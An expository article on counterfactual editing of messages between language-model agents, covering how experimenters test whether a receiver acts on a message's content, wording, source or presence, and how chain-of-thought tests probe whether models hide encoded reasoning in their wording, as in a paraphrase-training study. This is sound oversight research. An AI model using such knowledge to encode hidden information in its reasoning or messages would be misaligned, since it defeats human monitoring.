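# Counterfactual editing of messages between language-model agents

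## Messages between agents and the idea of editing them

Counterfactual editing is an experimental method for finding out how a message from one language-model agent affects another agent's behaviour. An experimenter changes a message the first agent has already written, keeps everything else the same, and has the second agent read the edited version and decide again. The method is called counterfactual because it tests what the second agent would have done if the message had been different. This can't be learned from a transcript, which records only what happened with the original message.

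### How a message reaches an agent

A language model continues a prompt by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, and the process repeats. An agent is a model that can act on the world. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request, such as a web search or a computer command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent divides up a research question and writes a task description for each of several subagents. The early descriptions were short. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

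The agent that writes a message is the sender, and the agent that reads it and then acts is the receiver. Usually only text passes between them. Software pastes it into the receiver's prompt, usually with a source label that identifies who wrote it. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for coordination in networks of agents, puts "Message from Emma:" in front of Emma's words and adds the result to the receiver's chat history. Commercial products label messages similarly. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, the receiver gets a message type, the recipient's name, a line beginning "Sender:" and then the text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, one working session can write to another, and the text arrives with the sender's name and a notice that it came from another session and not from the user.

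An agent that receives a message from another agent nearly always has other information to use as well. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), agents in a chain judge whether voters should recall a Taiwanese legislator, and each prompt contains blocks of evidence, then the previous agent's message, then the question. A "handoff", an arrangement covered in UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, goes further by showing the second agent the conversation history.

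### A choice between two servers

For example, a planning agent and an executing agent might maintain a website that has a live server, which customers use, and a test server, a private copy where a broken update harms nobody. The planner writes, "Deploy the update to the test server, not the live one." The executor reads this message and picks a server.

The executor picks a server by drawing from a probability distribution over possible actions. If *m* is the message and *h* is everything else that affects the decision (the executor's instructions, its history, the source label and the sampling settings), then the probability of action *a* is π(*a* | *h*, *m*). An experimenter cannot tell from one log entry showing the test server whether the probability of that choice was 0.97 or 0.6. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens,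 does not entirely remove the randomness. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on the model deepseek-v4-flash at temperature zero, and in one task, three attempts from identical histories produced three different answers.

Suppose the executor picks the test server, which is the correct choice and the one the planner asked for. At least four explanations fit. The executor may have read the planner's sentence and followed it. It may deploy to test servers first by habit, in which case an unrelated message would have had the same result. Something else in the prompt may have determined the choice, such as an earlier tool result showing that the live server is locked for maintenance. Or the executor may have reacted only to the word "test", because it is the first server name in the sentence. Since the choice is probabilistic, several of these explanations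 can be partly true together.

The receiver may not even have opened the message. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) had frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba act for different users in shared tasks, including a group food order. Blocking the agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did, which suggests that some agents had been acting without reading their messages.

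The same gap exists wherever agents appear to agree. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Convinced Whom?* that a transcript of a debate between models does not establish whether a peer changed an agent's mind, or what in the peer's message did so. If three agents give the same answer, they may have reached it independently and so provide three pieces of evidence, or two may have copied the third.

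### The basic procedure

The four stories about the executor come apart only when the message differs, so the experimenter makes it differ.

1. Log the run. Save the exact prompt that the receiver saw, the model version, the sampling settings and the state of any tools.
2. Stop before delivery, at the point where the planner has sent its message and the executor has not yet read it.
3. Edit the message. For instance, swap the servers: "Deploy the update to the live server, not the test one."
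4. Hold the receiver's instructions, history and settings fixed, along with the source label. If the original message also appears elsewhere in the prompt, in a shared log perhaps, that copy needs the same edit or the receiver will see two conflicting orders.
5. Sample the executor's action many times with the original message and many times with the edited one.
6. Compare the two sets of actions.

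Some invented numbers show how to read the result. With the original message, the executor picks the test server in 97 runs out of 100. If it does so in only 4 runs out of 100 after the swap, the message was steering the choice. If it still does so in 95, then habit or other evidence was doing the work and the planner's instruction was close to idle. A drop to 60 would point to a mixture. (How large a drop has to be before it exceeds sampling noise is a statistical question.)

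One edit does not separate all four explanations, however. After the swap, "live" is the first server name in the sentence, so an executor that follows the first name will switch servers just as a careful reader would. A second edit distinguishes them: "Do not deploy the update to the test server; use the live one." Here a careful reader would deploy to the live server, while an executor that follows the first name would deploy to the test server.

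Step 1 requires more than a list of messages, which is not enough to restore a system to an earlier state. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an automatic debugger that edits messages inside failed runs. They found the published failure logs unusable for this reason and had to collect new runs, saving a checkpoint at every step. Their debugger loads the checkpoint, changes one agent's message and resumes the run. It does this three times for each edit because runs vary randomly.

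Where an experimenter can see a model's internal probabilities, step 5 has a shortcut. Batra and colleagues append the opening of an answer to the receiver's prompt and read off the probability of each option as the next token. For a receiver that previously answered X and has just read a peer who answered Y, they compute the margin

log p(Y) − log p(X),

which is positive when the receiver leans towards the peer. At 0.9 against 0.1 it is log 9, or about 2.2. Swapping one version of the message for another in the same context then shows how far each version moves the margin, without hundreds of samples. The shortcut has a price, because it catches the receiver before it has reasoned. Among the answers that changed during debate, the early readout matched the answer that the receiver went on to write in 65.4% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 48.5% on Gemma-4-E4B-it.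 Where the receiver kept its earlier answer, the match was 97–99%. So the quick reading is least dependable for precisely the decisions that an edit test is about, and sampling the finished action remains the safer measure.

### Intervening and observing

Even a large collection of transcripts may not show whether a planner's message influenced an executor, because the two agents often draw on a common source. Suppose the planner names either the test server or the live server for each update, and both agents can see a ticket that marks some updates as risky. The planner writes "test" for the risky ones, and the executor, reading the ticket for itself, sends them to the test server. Message and action could then match in all of a thousand deployments even though the message has no influence. Editing the message removes the link between ticket and message, because the experimenter chooses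 the message without regard to the ticket and leaves the ticket unchanged. The edit is therefore an intervention, in which the experimenter sets the value of the supposed cause and watches for the effect.

This worry is older than language-model agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) studied small neural networks that learned to play simple matrix games and could send each other arbitrary symbols. They distinguished *positive signaling*, where a sender's messages carry information about what it observes or is about to do, from *positive listening*, where the messages change what the receiver does. Most measures then in use detected only signaling. In some trained pairs, the agents appeared to be communicating because the messages predicted the sender's next move, but the messages had no effect on the other agent. The survey *Emergent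 Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also concludes that a receiver could be ignoring even an informative message.

Correlation can also miss influence that exists. Lowe and colleagues describe a sender that always truthfully announces its move and a receiver that always plays the best reply, with payoffs drawn afresh each round. The receiver uses every message, but the best reply to a given message varies with the payoffs. Over many rounds, the receiver therefore plays both of its moves equally often after either message, and a measure that pools the rounds shows no relation between message and action. Their remedy, the causal influence of communication, is a kind of edit test. For one state of the game, they substitute each possible message in turn, record the receiver's action probabilities, and compute how much information the message gives about the action.

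The question is stricter for language-model agents. The symbols in those games had no meaning apart from their use, so any effect on the receiver counted as listening. The planner's sentence has a meaning that a competent outside reader would recognize, so an experimenter can ask whether the executor acts on that meaning or on some other property of the text.

Interventions also reveal errors in plausible diagnoses. After reading the log of one failed run, Ma and colleagues' debugger attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a data file. The debugger edited the instruction to tell the agent to open the file. The agent did so, but the task still failed. The agent had already opened that file in the original run. People also have trouble diagnosing failures from such logs. When Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 human-labelled failures, they judged the label for the decisive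 mistake uncertain in 14.

### Replay and rerun

After editing a message, the experimenter can run a replay or a rerun. A replay repeats only the receiver's next decision on a fixed history, so in the server example it ends when the executor names a server. A rerun generates every later message and tool result anew, so it continues through the deployment, the error messages and the planner's response to them.

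*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays 38,400 decisions from games between pairs of agents. Each replay keeps the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the instruction to choose an action, but inserts one of two standard messages from the partner. One message appeals to mutual benefit, and the other puts the partner's own interest first. Because the two versions are otherwise identical up to the decision, any difference in the action must come from the inserted message or from sampling noise.

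Reruns are noisier, and a careless one can mislead. Luan and colleagues examined 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks. Restarting the task from the beginning reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time. Restoring the recorded history up to the point of failure and running the system live from there raised this to 80.78%, with larger gains when there was more history to restore. (They call this procedure "replay", but it is a rerun as defined above because the system continues live.) They also restarted 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. An experimenter who edited a message and then restarted the whole task would therefore see many outcomes change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

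Even with the history restored, a rerun's final outcome depends on much besides the message. Ma and colleagues examined 99 edited attempts by GPT-4o agents at questions from GAIA, a benchmark that calls for web research, and classed 57.6% as inconclusive. Often the agents had failed to carry out the edited instruction, in one case because the browsing agent could not scroll to the bottom of a page. A replay is better for the narrow question of whether the executor acts on the planner's sentence, while a rerun tests whether the sentence affected the final outcome, which is sometimes the more practical question.

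### Why overseers want the answer

People supervise systems of agents largely by reading what the agents write to one another. Claude Code, for example, can hold a message from another session until the user approves it in a dialog that shows the sender and a preview. Suppose a supervisor approves the planner's message about the test server. The approval protects the live server only if the executor's choice depends on what the message says. If the executor acts out of habit regardless of the message, neither approving nor rewriting the message would prevent a bad deployment. If the executor reacts to a stray word, it may do something the supervisor didn't approve.

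Messages between agents matter more as their number grows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that interactions between agents may come to outnumber those involving people, while existing institutions still assume that oversight at human speed is enough. In some products, the developer cannot read the messages. OpenAI's service, for example, encrypts the text of messages that pass through the developer's application but leaves the author and recipient visible. A developer would therefore need OpenAI's cooperation to run an edit test on the text.

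## Content, wording, source and presence: four things a receiver may respond to

The planner's sentence about the test server could affect the executor in four ways. The executor may respond to the content, meaning what a competent outside reader would take the sentence to mean. It may respond to the wording, such as the order of the server names or the tone. It may respond to the source, complying because the label names the planner, regardless of the content. Or it may respond to the message's presence, becoming more cautious when any message arrives. "The executor acted on the message" could describe any of these, so an experimenter needs a stricter definition.

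### Acting on the stated content

The executor's policy is the distribution π(*a* | *h*, *m*) over its actions, and *D* measures the distance between two policies. A simple choice for *D* is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all the actions. With two servers, this equals the change in the probability of either server, so a fall from 0.97 to 0.04 is a distance of 0.93. Let ε be the largest distance that the experimenter will attribute to the disturbance that any edit causes.

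A receiver is sensitive to content if its policy changes when the content changes and the form stays the same. For an edited message *m*′ of that kind,

*D*(π(· | *h*, *m*), π(· | *h*, *m*′)) > ε.

It is invariant to wording if its policy stays put when the form changes and the content does not. For every such rewording *m*″,

*D*(π(· | *h*, *m*), π(· | *h*, *m*″)) ≤ ε.

The directional condition concerns where the action goes. If the new content points to action *a*′, then *a*′ must become more likely:

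π(*a*′ | *h*, *m*′) − π(*a*′ | *h*, *m*) > ε.

A receiver acts on the stated content of *m* in context *h* when all three conditions hold. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether the receiver understands anything.

The directional condition implies sensitivity, because no single action can gain more probability than the total variation distance. Sensitivity still merits a separate definition because an experimenter can check it without working out which action the new content points to, which can take some work. For example, "The live server is locked" points to the test server if the executor must deploy today, and to waiting if it need not. The directional condition matters more when there are more options. With two servers, an executor that abandons one must pick the other. If it can also choose a third server or stop and ask, a large change of policy may have nothing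 to do with the new instruction.

Some conditions are harder to establish than others. One edit can demonstrate sensitivity, but no finite number of paraphrases can prove invariance, because it covers every rewording. "Same form, different content" is also an idealisation, since even inserting "not" alters the text. In practice, ε cannot be zero either. In the social-deduction games of *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), 16.0% of votes changed in the control condition, and rewriting messages in a blunt style raised that by only 1.0 percentage point, with an interval that includes zero.

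The last two conditions have a precedent in software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced two tests for language models. In an invariance test, an edit to the input should leave the output unchanged, and in a directional expectation test, it should move the output in a known direction. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed both. Switching place names in tweets about airlines changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases, and adding an insult such as "You are lame" made the prediction more positive in 34.6%. Neither test requires knowing the correct label for the original tweet. Tests of messages between agents can work the same way, because it is clear what an edited instruction calls for even though the best action is often unknown. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a directional test to agents by swapping an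 entry in the sender's table, leaving the receiver's own context unchanged, and checking whether the final answer follows the swapped entry.

### Two edits, four outcomes

A rewording test and a negation test together have four possible outcomes. Take these three versions of the planner's message:

- Original: "Deploy the update to the test server, not the live one."
- Rewording: "Leave the live server alone and put the update on the test server."
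- Negation: "Do not deploy the update to the test server; use the live one."

Four imaginary executors all pick the test server after the original, but they differ after the edits.

| Outcome | An executor that would produce it | After rewording | After negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the content | Does what the message asks | Test | Live |
| Ignores the message | Always uses the test server | Test | Test |
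| Follows wording only | Uses the first server named | Live | Test |
| Reacts to both | Obeys messages that open with "Deploy", otherwise uses the live server | Live | Live |

The last executor is a partial reader. It would switch correctly when given "Deploy the update to the live server, not the test one", but would not follow a polite paraphrase of the same order. Developers could plausibly produce such an agent by training it on messages in one fixed format. ε matters here because an executor whose choices are simply unstable could appear in the same row.

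These outcomes depend on the pair of edits chosen, so it is risky to treat them as types of agent. The executor that uses the first server named, for example, can pass as a reader of content. This happens if the experimenter chooses a rewording that keeps the names in order, "Put the update on the test server rather than the live one", and for the other edit swaps the two names instead of negating. The executor then stays with the test server after the rewording and moves to the live server after the swap. With the order-keeping rewording and the original negation, it appears to ignore the message. With an order-changing rewording and the swap, it appears to react to both. One crude rule can therefore produce all four outcomes. To rule it out, the experimenter has to think of it first and choose edits after which an executor following it would act differently from a competent reader.

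### Signalling, listening and causal influence

Of the two properties that Lowe and colleagues distinguish in agents with invented signals, positive signaling concerns only the sender. Positive listening concerns the receiver, and its formal definition requires at least one message *m* for which

‖π(*o*, **0**) − π(*o*, *m*)‖ > 0,

where *o* is what the receiver observes and **0** is an empty message.

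Lowe and colleagues tested whether their agents' signalling was useful by replacing every message with a random symbol before delivery, throughout training. The dependence between a sender's messages and its own next action was about as strong as before (0.198 against 0.202 in games with two moves each). This happened because one network produced both the action and the message, and the features that separated the actions also separated the messages. With separate networks, the dependence fell to 0.028. The receivers had little reason to use the messages anyway, because the payoffs they could already see predicted the other agent's move about as well.

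A language model also produces its messages and its actions with the same network. A planner's message may therefore match the planner's own later behaviour very closely, but that match is not evidence about the executor.

Positive listening is a much looser standard than acting on content. It compares a message with no message, so an executor that becomes cautious whenever any message arrives would satisfy it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version, positive listening with sensitivity. Lowe and colleagues themselves point out that neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data, so blanking the message may disrupt a receiver that was getting no useful information from it.

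Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the message with other messages the sender could have sent. They average the receiver's policy over those alternatives and measure how far the actual message moves the receiver from the average:

influence = *D*<sub>KL</sub>[ *p*(*a* | *m*, *s*) ‖ Σ<sub>*m̃*</sub> *p*(*a* | *m̃*, *s*) *p*(*m̃* | *s*) ].

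Here *s* is the receiver's situation, *m̃* runs over the possible messages, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Suppose the planner was equally likely to name either server, and the executor picks the test server with probability 0.97 after one message and 0.04 after the other. The average is 0.505, and the influence of the first message is

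0.97 log(0.97/0.505) + 0.03 log(0.03/0.495) ≈ 0.55.

If the second probability were 0.95 instead of 0.04, the influence would be about 0.001. The average influence over all the messages is the mutual information between message and action, which Lowe and colleagues use as the basis for their measure, causal influence of communication.

Jaques and colleagues measure the counterfactual effect of a message in one situation, rather than its average effect across situations. Everything else in that situation must stay fixed, including the receiver's internal memory. They used influence as a training reward in two games about gathering apples and found it concentrated in a few moments, since an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Receivers changed their actions only when a message was useful to them. An executor may likewise rely on the planner's message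 for one deployment and not need it for the next fifty, so the planner's average influence can be low even if the executor pays close attention when it matters.

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* treats high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. High causal influence is not sufficient to show that a receiver acts on a message's stated content. The executor that uses the first server named would score 0.55 in the calculation above if the two messages differed by a swap. An executor that reliably did the opposite of what the planner asked would get the same score, because the divergence measures how far a policy moves but not in which direction. A test of wording is needed to identify the first executor, and a test of direction is needed to identify the second.

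### Separating presence from content

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, released in July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2027) applied these measures to language-model agents. The sender in their audit passes on its key-value cache, the internal vectors that a model stores as it processes text, instead of text itself. The audit replaces those vectors before they reach the receiver. The same reasoning applies to text messages, because it depends only on comparing what the receiver does after different messages.

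The experiment tested the receiver in four settings. In the first, it got no message. In the second, it got a message that the sender had produced for a different question from the same test, roughly matched for length. In the third, it got a message that it had generated for itself through the same channel and with the same amount of computation. In the fourth, it got the sender's real message about the current question. Messages from other questions can also serve as a baseline when agents communicate in text.

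Writing *U* for the receiver's accuracy in each setting, the overall effect of the message splits into two parts:

*U*<sub>current</sub> − *U*<sub>none</sub> = (*U*<sub>other</sub> − *U*<sub>none</sub>) + (*U*<sub>current</sub> − *U*<sub>other</sub>).

The split is exact, since *U*<sub>other</sub> cancels. The first part is what a message does even when it concerns the wrong question, and the second is what content about the right question adds. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the results for Qwen3-4B were

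−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17 percentage points.

Receiving a message about another question lowered the model's score by about six points, and having the right content recovered most of the loss, so the total effect was small. The confidence intervals for both parts exclude zero. For the larger Qwen3-8B the estimated effects reversed. A message about another question added 3.96 points and the right content took away 2.29, for a total gain of 1.67. On the harder problems of MATH-500, Qwen3-4B gained 15.00 points from communication, and 8.33 of those points remained when the message was about a different problem. The samples were small (100 GSM8K questions for the 4B model, 60 for the 8B, and 60 or fewer from MATH-500), so the reversal in particular may not last, but whatever the exact figures, a total can hide two large and opposite effects.

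The audit also shows that influence and usefulness do not always go together. Some runs with Qwen3-4B had large changes in the probabilities for the answer's first token but no gain in accuracy, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose in some runs where those probabilities barely changed.

For text, the split leaves out a distinction. A message about another question differs from the real one in wording as well as content, so the second part mixes the two. An experimenter working with text could add a setting with a paraphrase of the real message and split the total again:

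*U*<sub>current</sub> − *U*<sub>none</sub> = (*U*<sub>other</sub> − *U*<sub>none</sub>) + (*U*<sub>paraphrase</sub> − *U*<sub>other</sub>) + (*U*<sub>current</sub> − *U*<sub>paraphrase</sub>).

The last term is then the effect of the original wording. This sum is also exact, but the size of each part depends on which paraphrase and which other messages the experimenter picks. Zhang and Emu reduced that dependence by averaging over four other messages per question.

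"Source" can mean either the agent that produced the message or the agent named in the source label. The self-generated setting tests whether the producer matters. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did no better with the sender's message than with its own (the difference was −2.00 points, with an interval that includes zero), so the useful content did not have to come from a second agent. To test the effect of the label, an experimenter changes it and keeps the text the same. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* does this by attributing a partner's words to the receiver itself. The label is part of *h* in the definitions above, so the content and wording tests hold it fixed.

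### Tone that carries evidence

All of this assumes that an experimenter can change a message's wording and keep its content. Tone makes that difficult. The logician Gottlob Frege held that "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, although the second conveys contempt. In *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, Sander (2019) reconstructs Frege's view that such colouring affects neither the truth of a sentence nor what follows from it. "And" and "but" differ in the same way. This suggests a workable rule that an edit preserves content if the two versions are true in the same circumstances and support the same inferences. Under this rule, politeness is part of a message's wording rather than its content.

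Deleting a hedge changes a message's content as well as its wording. "The live server is locked" implies that a deployment there will fail, but "The live server may be locked" does not. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) accordingly varies epistemic stance ("might" against "definitely") separately from tone. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), by contrast, treats confidence as separate from content. Its agents attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer, and the paper treats the score as scaling the answer's influence.

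The hardest case is a hesitant tone that changes no claim but is still evidence. Suppose a planner writes "Right, well, the test server, then" mostly when it has not checked the ticket. An executor that has learned this and checks the ticket itself behaves sensibly but fails the invariance condition.

The nearest evidence on how often tone of this kind is informative concerns explicit hedges. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence from how consistently it repeated the claim when sampled again, then averaged this for each hedging phrase. Within one task, a phrase predicted confidence with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Across tasks, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Much of the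 apparent consistency in how models ranked the phrases from task to task came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, leaving those out cut the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.27. So an executor may learn something from whether a planner hedges, but a good deal less from its choice between "probably" and "I think".

No definition of content settles this for every purpose. Sander notes that Frege thought the essential distinctions depend on one's aim. A supervisor who wants to know whether approving the planner's words controls the executor should count a response to hesitant tone as a response to wording, even if the response is reasonable. A developer who wants good deployments might welcome the same response. The experimenter should decide before the test which differences count as content, and edit stance and tone separately.

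### Implied requests, private terms and irrelevant truths

Suppose the executor asks whether to deploy to the live server and the planner replies, "Customers are using it all afternoon." The reply does not literally refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a parallel case in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she answers that she has to work. Barb has implied that she is not going, but she has not said so in the strict sense introduced by the philosopher H. P. Grice. A looser sense of "say" is better for an edit test. A competent outside reader would take the planner's reply as a no, so the refusal belongs to the stated content. This reader must see the executor's question as well as the reply, because even a simple question can be ambiguous without context. In *DRInQ* (2026), for example, "Don't you feel cold?" may be a criticism or a prompt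 to do something.

Implied meaning usually survives rewording, so "People will be on it until five" should have the same effect on the executor as the original message. (One exception is "This is a widgeon", given in answer to a question about a bird's English name, which no longer conveys that name when translated into German.) A speaker can also cancel an implied meaning. Adding "but go ahead anyway" is a good meaning-changing edit because it removes the refusal and leaves every original word in place. If the executor deploys to the live server with or without the addition, it may be ignoring the message, or it may have understood only the literal statement about customers. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that smaller and open-source models often rely on literal readings, so it is worth testing the second explanation with an explicit "no".

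A competent outside reader may not understand private terms. If the planner and executor have agreed to call the test server "blue", then "Push it to blue" has a definite content for them but not for a stranger. If the agreement appears in the saved history, a reader of that history can learn the term, and the experimenter can treat it like any other word. Replacing "blue" with "azure" would then be a bad paraphrase, since it breaks the agreement. If the term arose in training or in an unlogged session, no outsider can recover its meaning from the record, and it counts as an unstated cue under this report's definitions.

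Evidence on how readily agents develop such terms is mixed. The title of *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) indicates that models can develop them, but the paper also describes earlier work in which pairs of AI agents failed to and became less accurate over the rounds. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), agents successfully described pictures to each other without settling on terms particular to their partner. People shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while the agents shortened theirs only a little.

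Finally, a message may be true but irrelevant to the choice. "The test server's case is grey" gives no reason to choose either server, so the directional condition does not apply and the executor is right to ignore the sentence. If its choice shifts anyway, the cause must be the message's presence or wording, perhaps the mere mention of "test". Irrelevant messages are hard to write because readers assume that a remark is relevant. For example, "The test server got a new disk this morning" only reports a disk change, but an executor choosing a server could reasonably take it as a recommendation.

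## The model for the method: tests of chain-of-thought reasoning

Edit tests on messages have a close precedent in research on single models. A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers. This chain of thought may be only a justification for an answer the model reached from the question alone, although readers tend to treat it as the explanation. The transcript looks the same in both cases. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Experimenters cannot simply read that process from inside the network, so many tests check only whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The experimenter edits the reasoning and has the model answer again.

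### Four edits to a model's own reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used four such edits. Their results come from an older generation of models. The main model was a 175-billion-parameter chat model that reasoned because it was prompted to think step by step, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences. They gave it eight multiple-choice tests and sampled its reasoning 100 times for each question.

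Cutting the reasoning short tests whether the answer was settled early. The experimenter keeps only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, each time asking the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the other four made no difference. Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of unchanged answers against the share of reasoning kept, and measured the area above the curve. An area of zero means that cutting never changed the answer, and a larger area means that the answer depended more on the reasoning.

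Inserting a mistake is another way to test the same thing. A second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the tested model continues reasoning from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the tested model got 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

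| Test | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
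| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the last three tests in the table. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA the answers depended heavily on the reasoning but it barely helped, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. Zhang and Emu found a similar mismatch between influence and usefulness in messages. The areas for inserted mistakes are larger on every test, but some of the difference may be noise, because the model writes fresh reasoning after the mistake and might have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

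Researchers can replace the reasoning with filler to test whether the model benefits only from the computation that extra tokens allow. If so, a row of dots should help as much as sentences do. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

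Paraphrasing tests whether the wording carries information that a human reader would miss, which researchers call encoded reasoning. Another model, which could not see the question, reworded the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the tested model continued from there. The closing sentences usually state the answer, so rewording them would test nothing. Accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence that the benefit from reasoning does not come from its wording. It is weaker evidence about individual answers, because accuracy would stay the same if as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

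How much a model depended on its reasoning also varied with its size. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. In a separate set of addition problems, models depended less on their reasoning when they were larger and when the sums were easier. This is probably because a more capable model can already answer without the reasoning.

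Later experiments with the same edits showed that the earlier tests lacked a control. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting its reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the removed part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the apparent dependence on content therefore came from disturbing the format. Some dependence on content remained, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones. Edits can also understate dependence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) edited single steps and found that this rarely mattered, because the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps. A small effect from one edit can thus mean that the edited step is redundant, even if the model depends on the reasoning as a whole.

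### Training on paraphrased reasoning

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. This training rewards correct answers and might also reward an efficient private code. For example, a model could store one bit of information by choosing a bulleted list over a numbered one, then use that bit later. In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (March 2025), Fabien Roger looked for such a code in the reasoning, or "scratchpad", of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

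The direct approach is to reword each paragraph as the model produces it. In exploratory work, Roger found that this seemed to distract the model. Asking it to split its thoughts into marked blocks, without any rewording, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%. If the blocks and the paraphrasing had been introduced together, the drop could easily have been mistaken for evidence of encoded reasoning.

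Roger therefore moved the edit into training:

1. Collect 10,000 scratchpads with correct answers to mathematical problems from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them, following rules that standardise the style.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to produce the original scratchpads, and another to produce the paraphrased ones.
4. Compare the two copies on 1,500 attempts at MATH problems.

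If the wording held information needed for the mathematics, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. The two copies' scores were very close. Roger later put the standard error at about one percentage point, and an estimate in the same discussion implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Two controls did poorly, one with an empty scratchpad and one that counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so the reasoning did more than give the model extra time. Four weaker base models scored much lower overall, but paraphrasing the scratchpads made little difference for them too.

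Roger also tried deleting words at random, on one of the weaker base models. Deleting 5% of the words reduced performance slightly and deleting 20% reduced it a lot, whether the scratchpads were original or paraphrased. Roger considers this result ambiguous because random deletion might break a fragile code, but it also produces text that is hard for a model to imitate.

One objection in the comments on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* is that a consistent paraphraser could preserve a code. Suppose the model always writes an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one. The bulleted list now predicts the equation, and a model trained on the paraphrases can learn the new version of the code. Roger agreed that this was a concern and that it was unclear how close the paraphraser came to such a one-for-one translation.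 Roger hoped that it rewrote different styles into a single style, or that its choices varied randomly because it sampled at temperature 1. Either would break the link between the list and the equation.

Roger then estimated how much could have survived. If paraphrasing destroyed at least 20% of any code, and the loss of accuracy is proportional to the damage, the code contributes at most

1.4 / 0.2 = 7 percentage points.

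Scratchpads as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The 20% is the weak part of this calculation, because it is Roger's judgement from looking at the paraphrases. Roger calls the argument a rough sketch and notes that a small part of the visible reasoning might account for most of the benefit. By the same logic, a gap of 5 points in a future model would allow a contribution of up to 25 points, and Roger would find such a gap very concerning.

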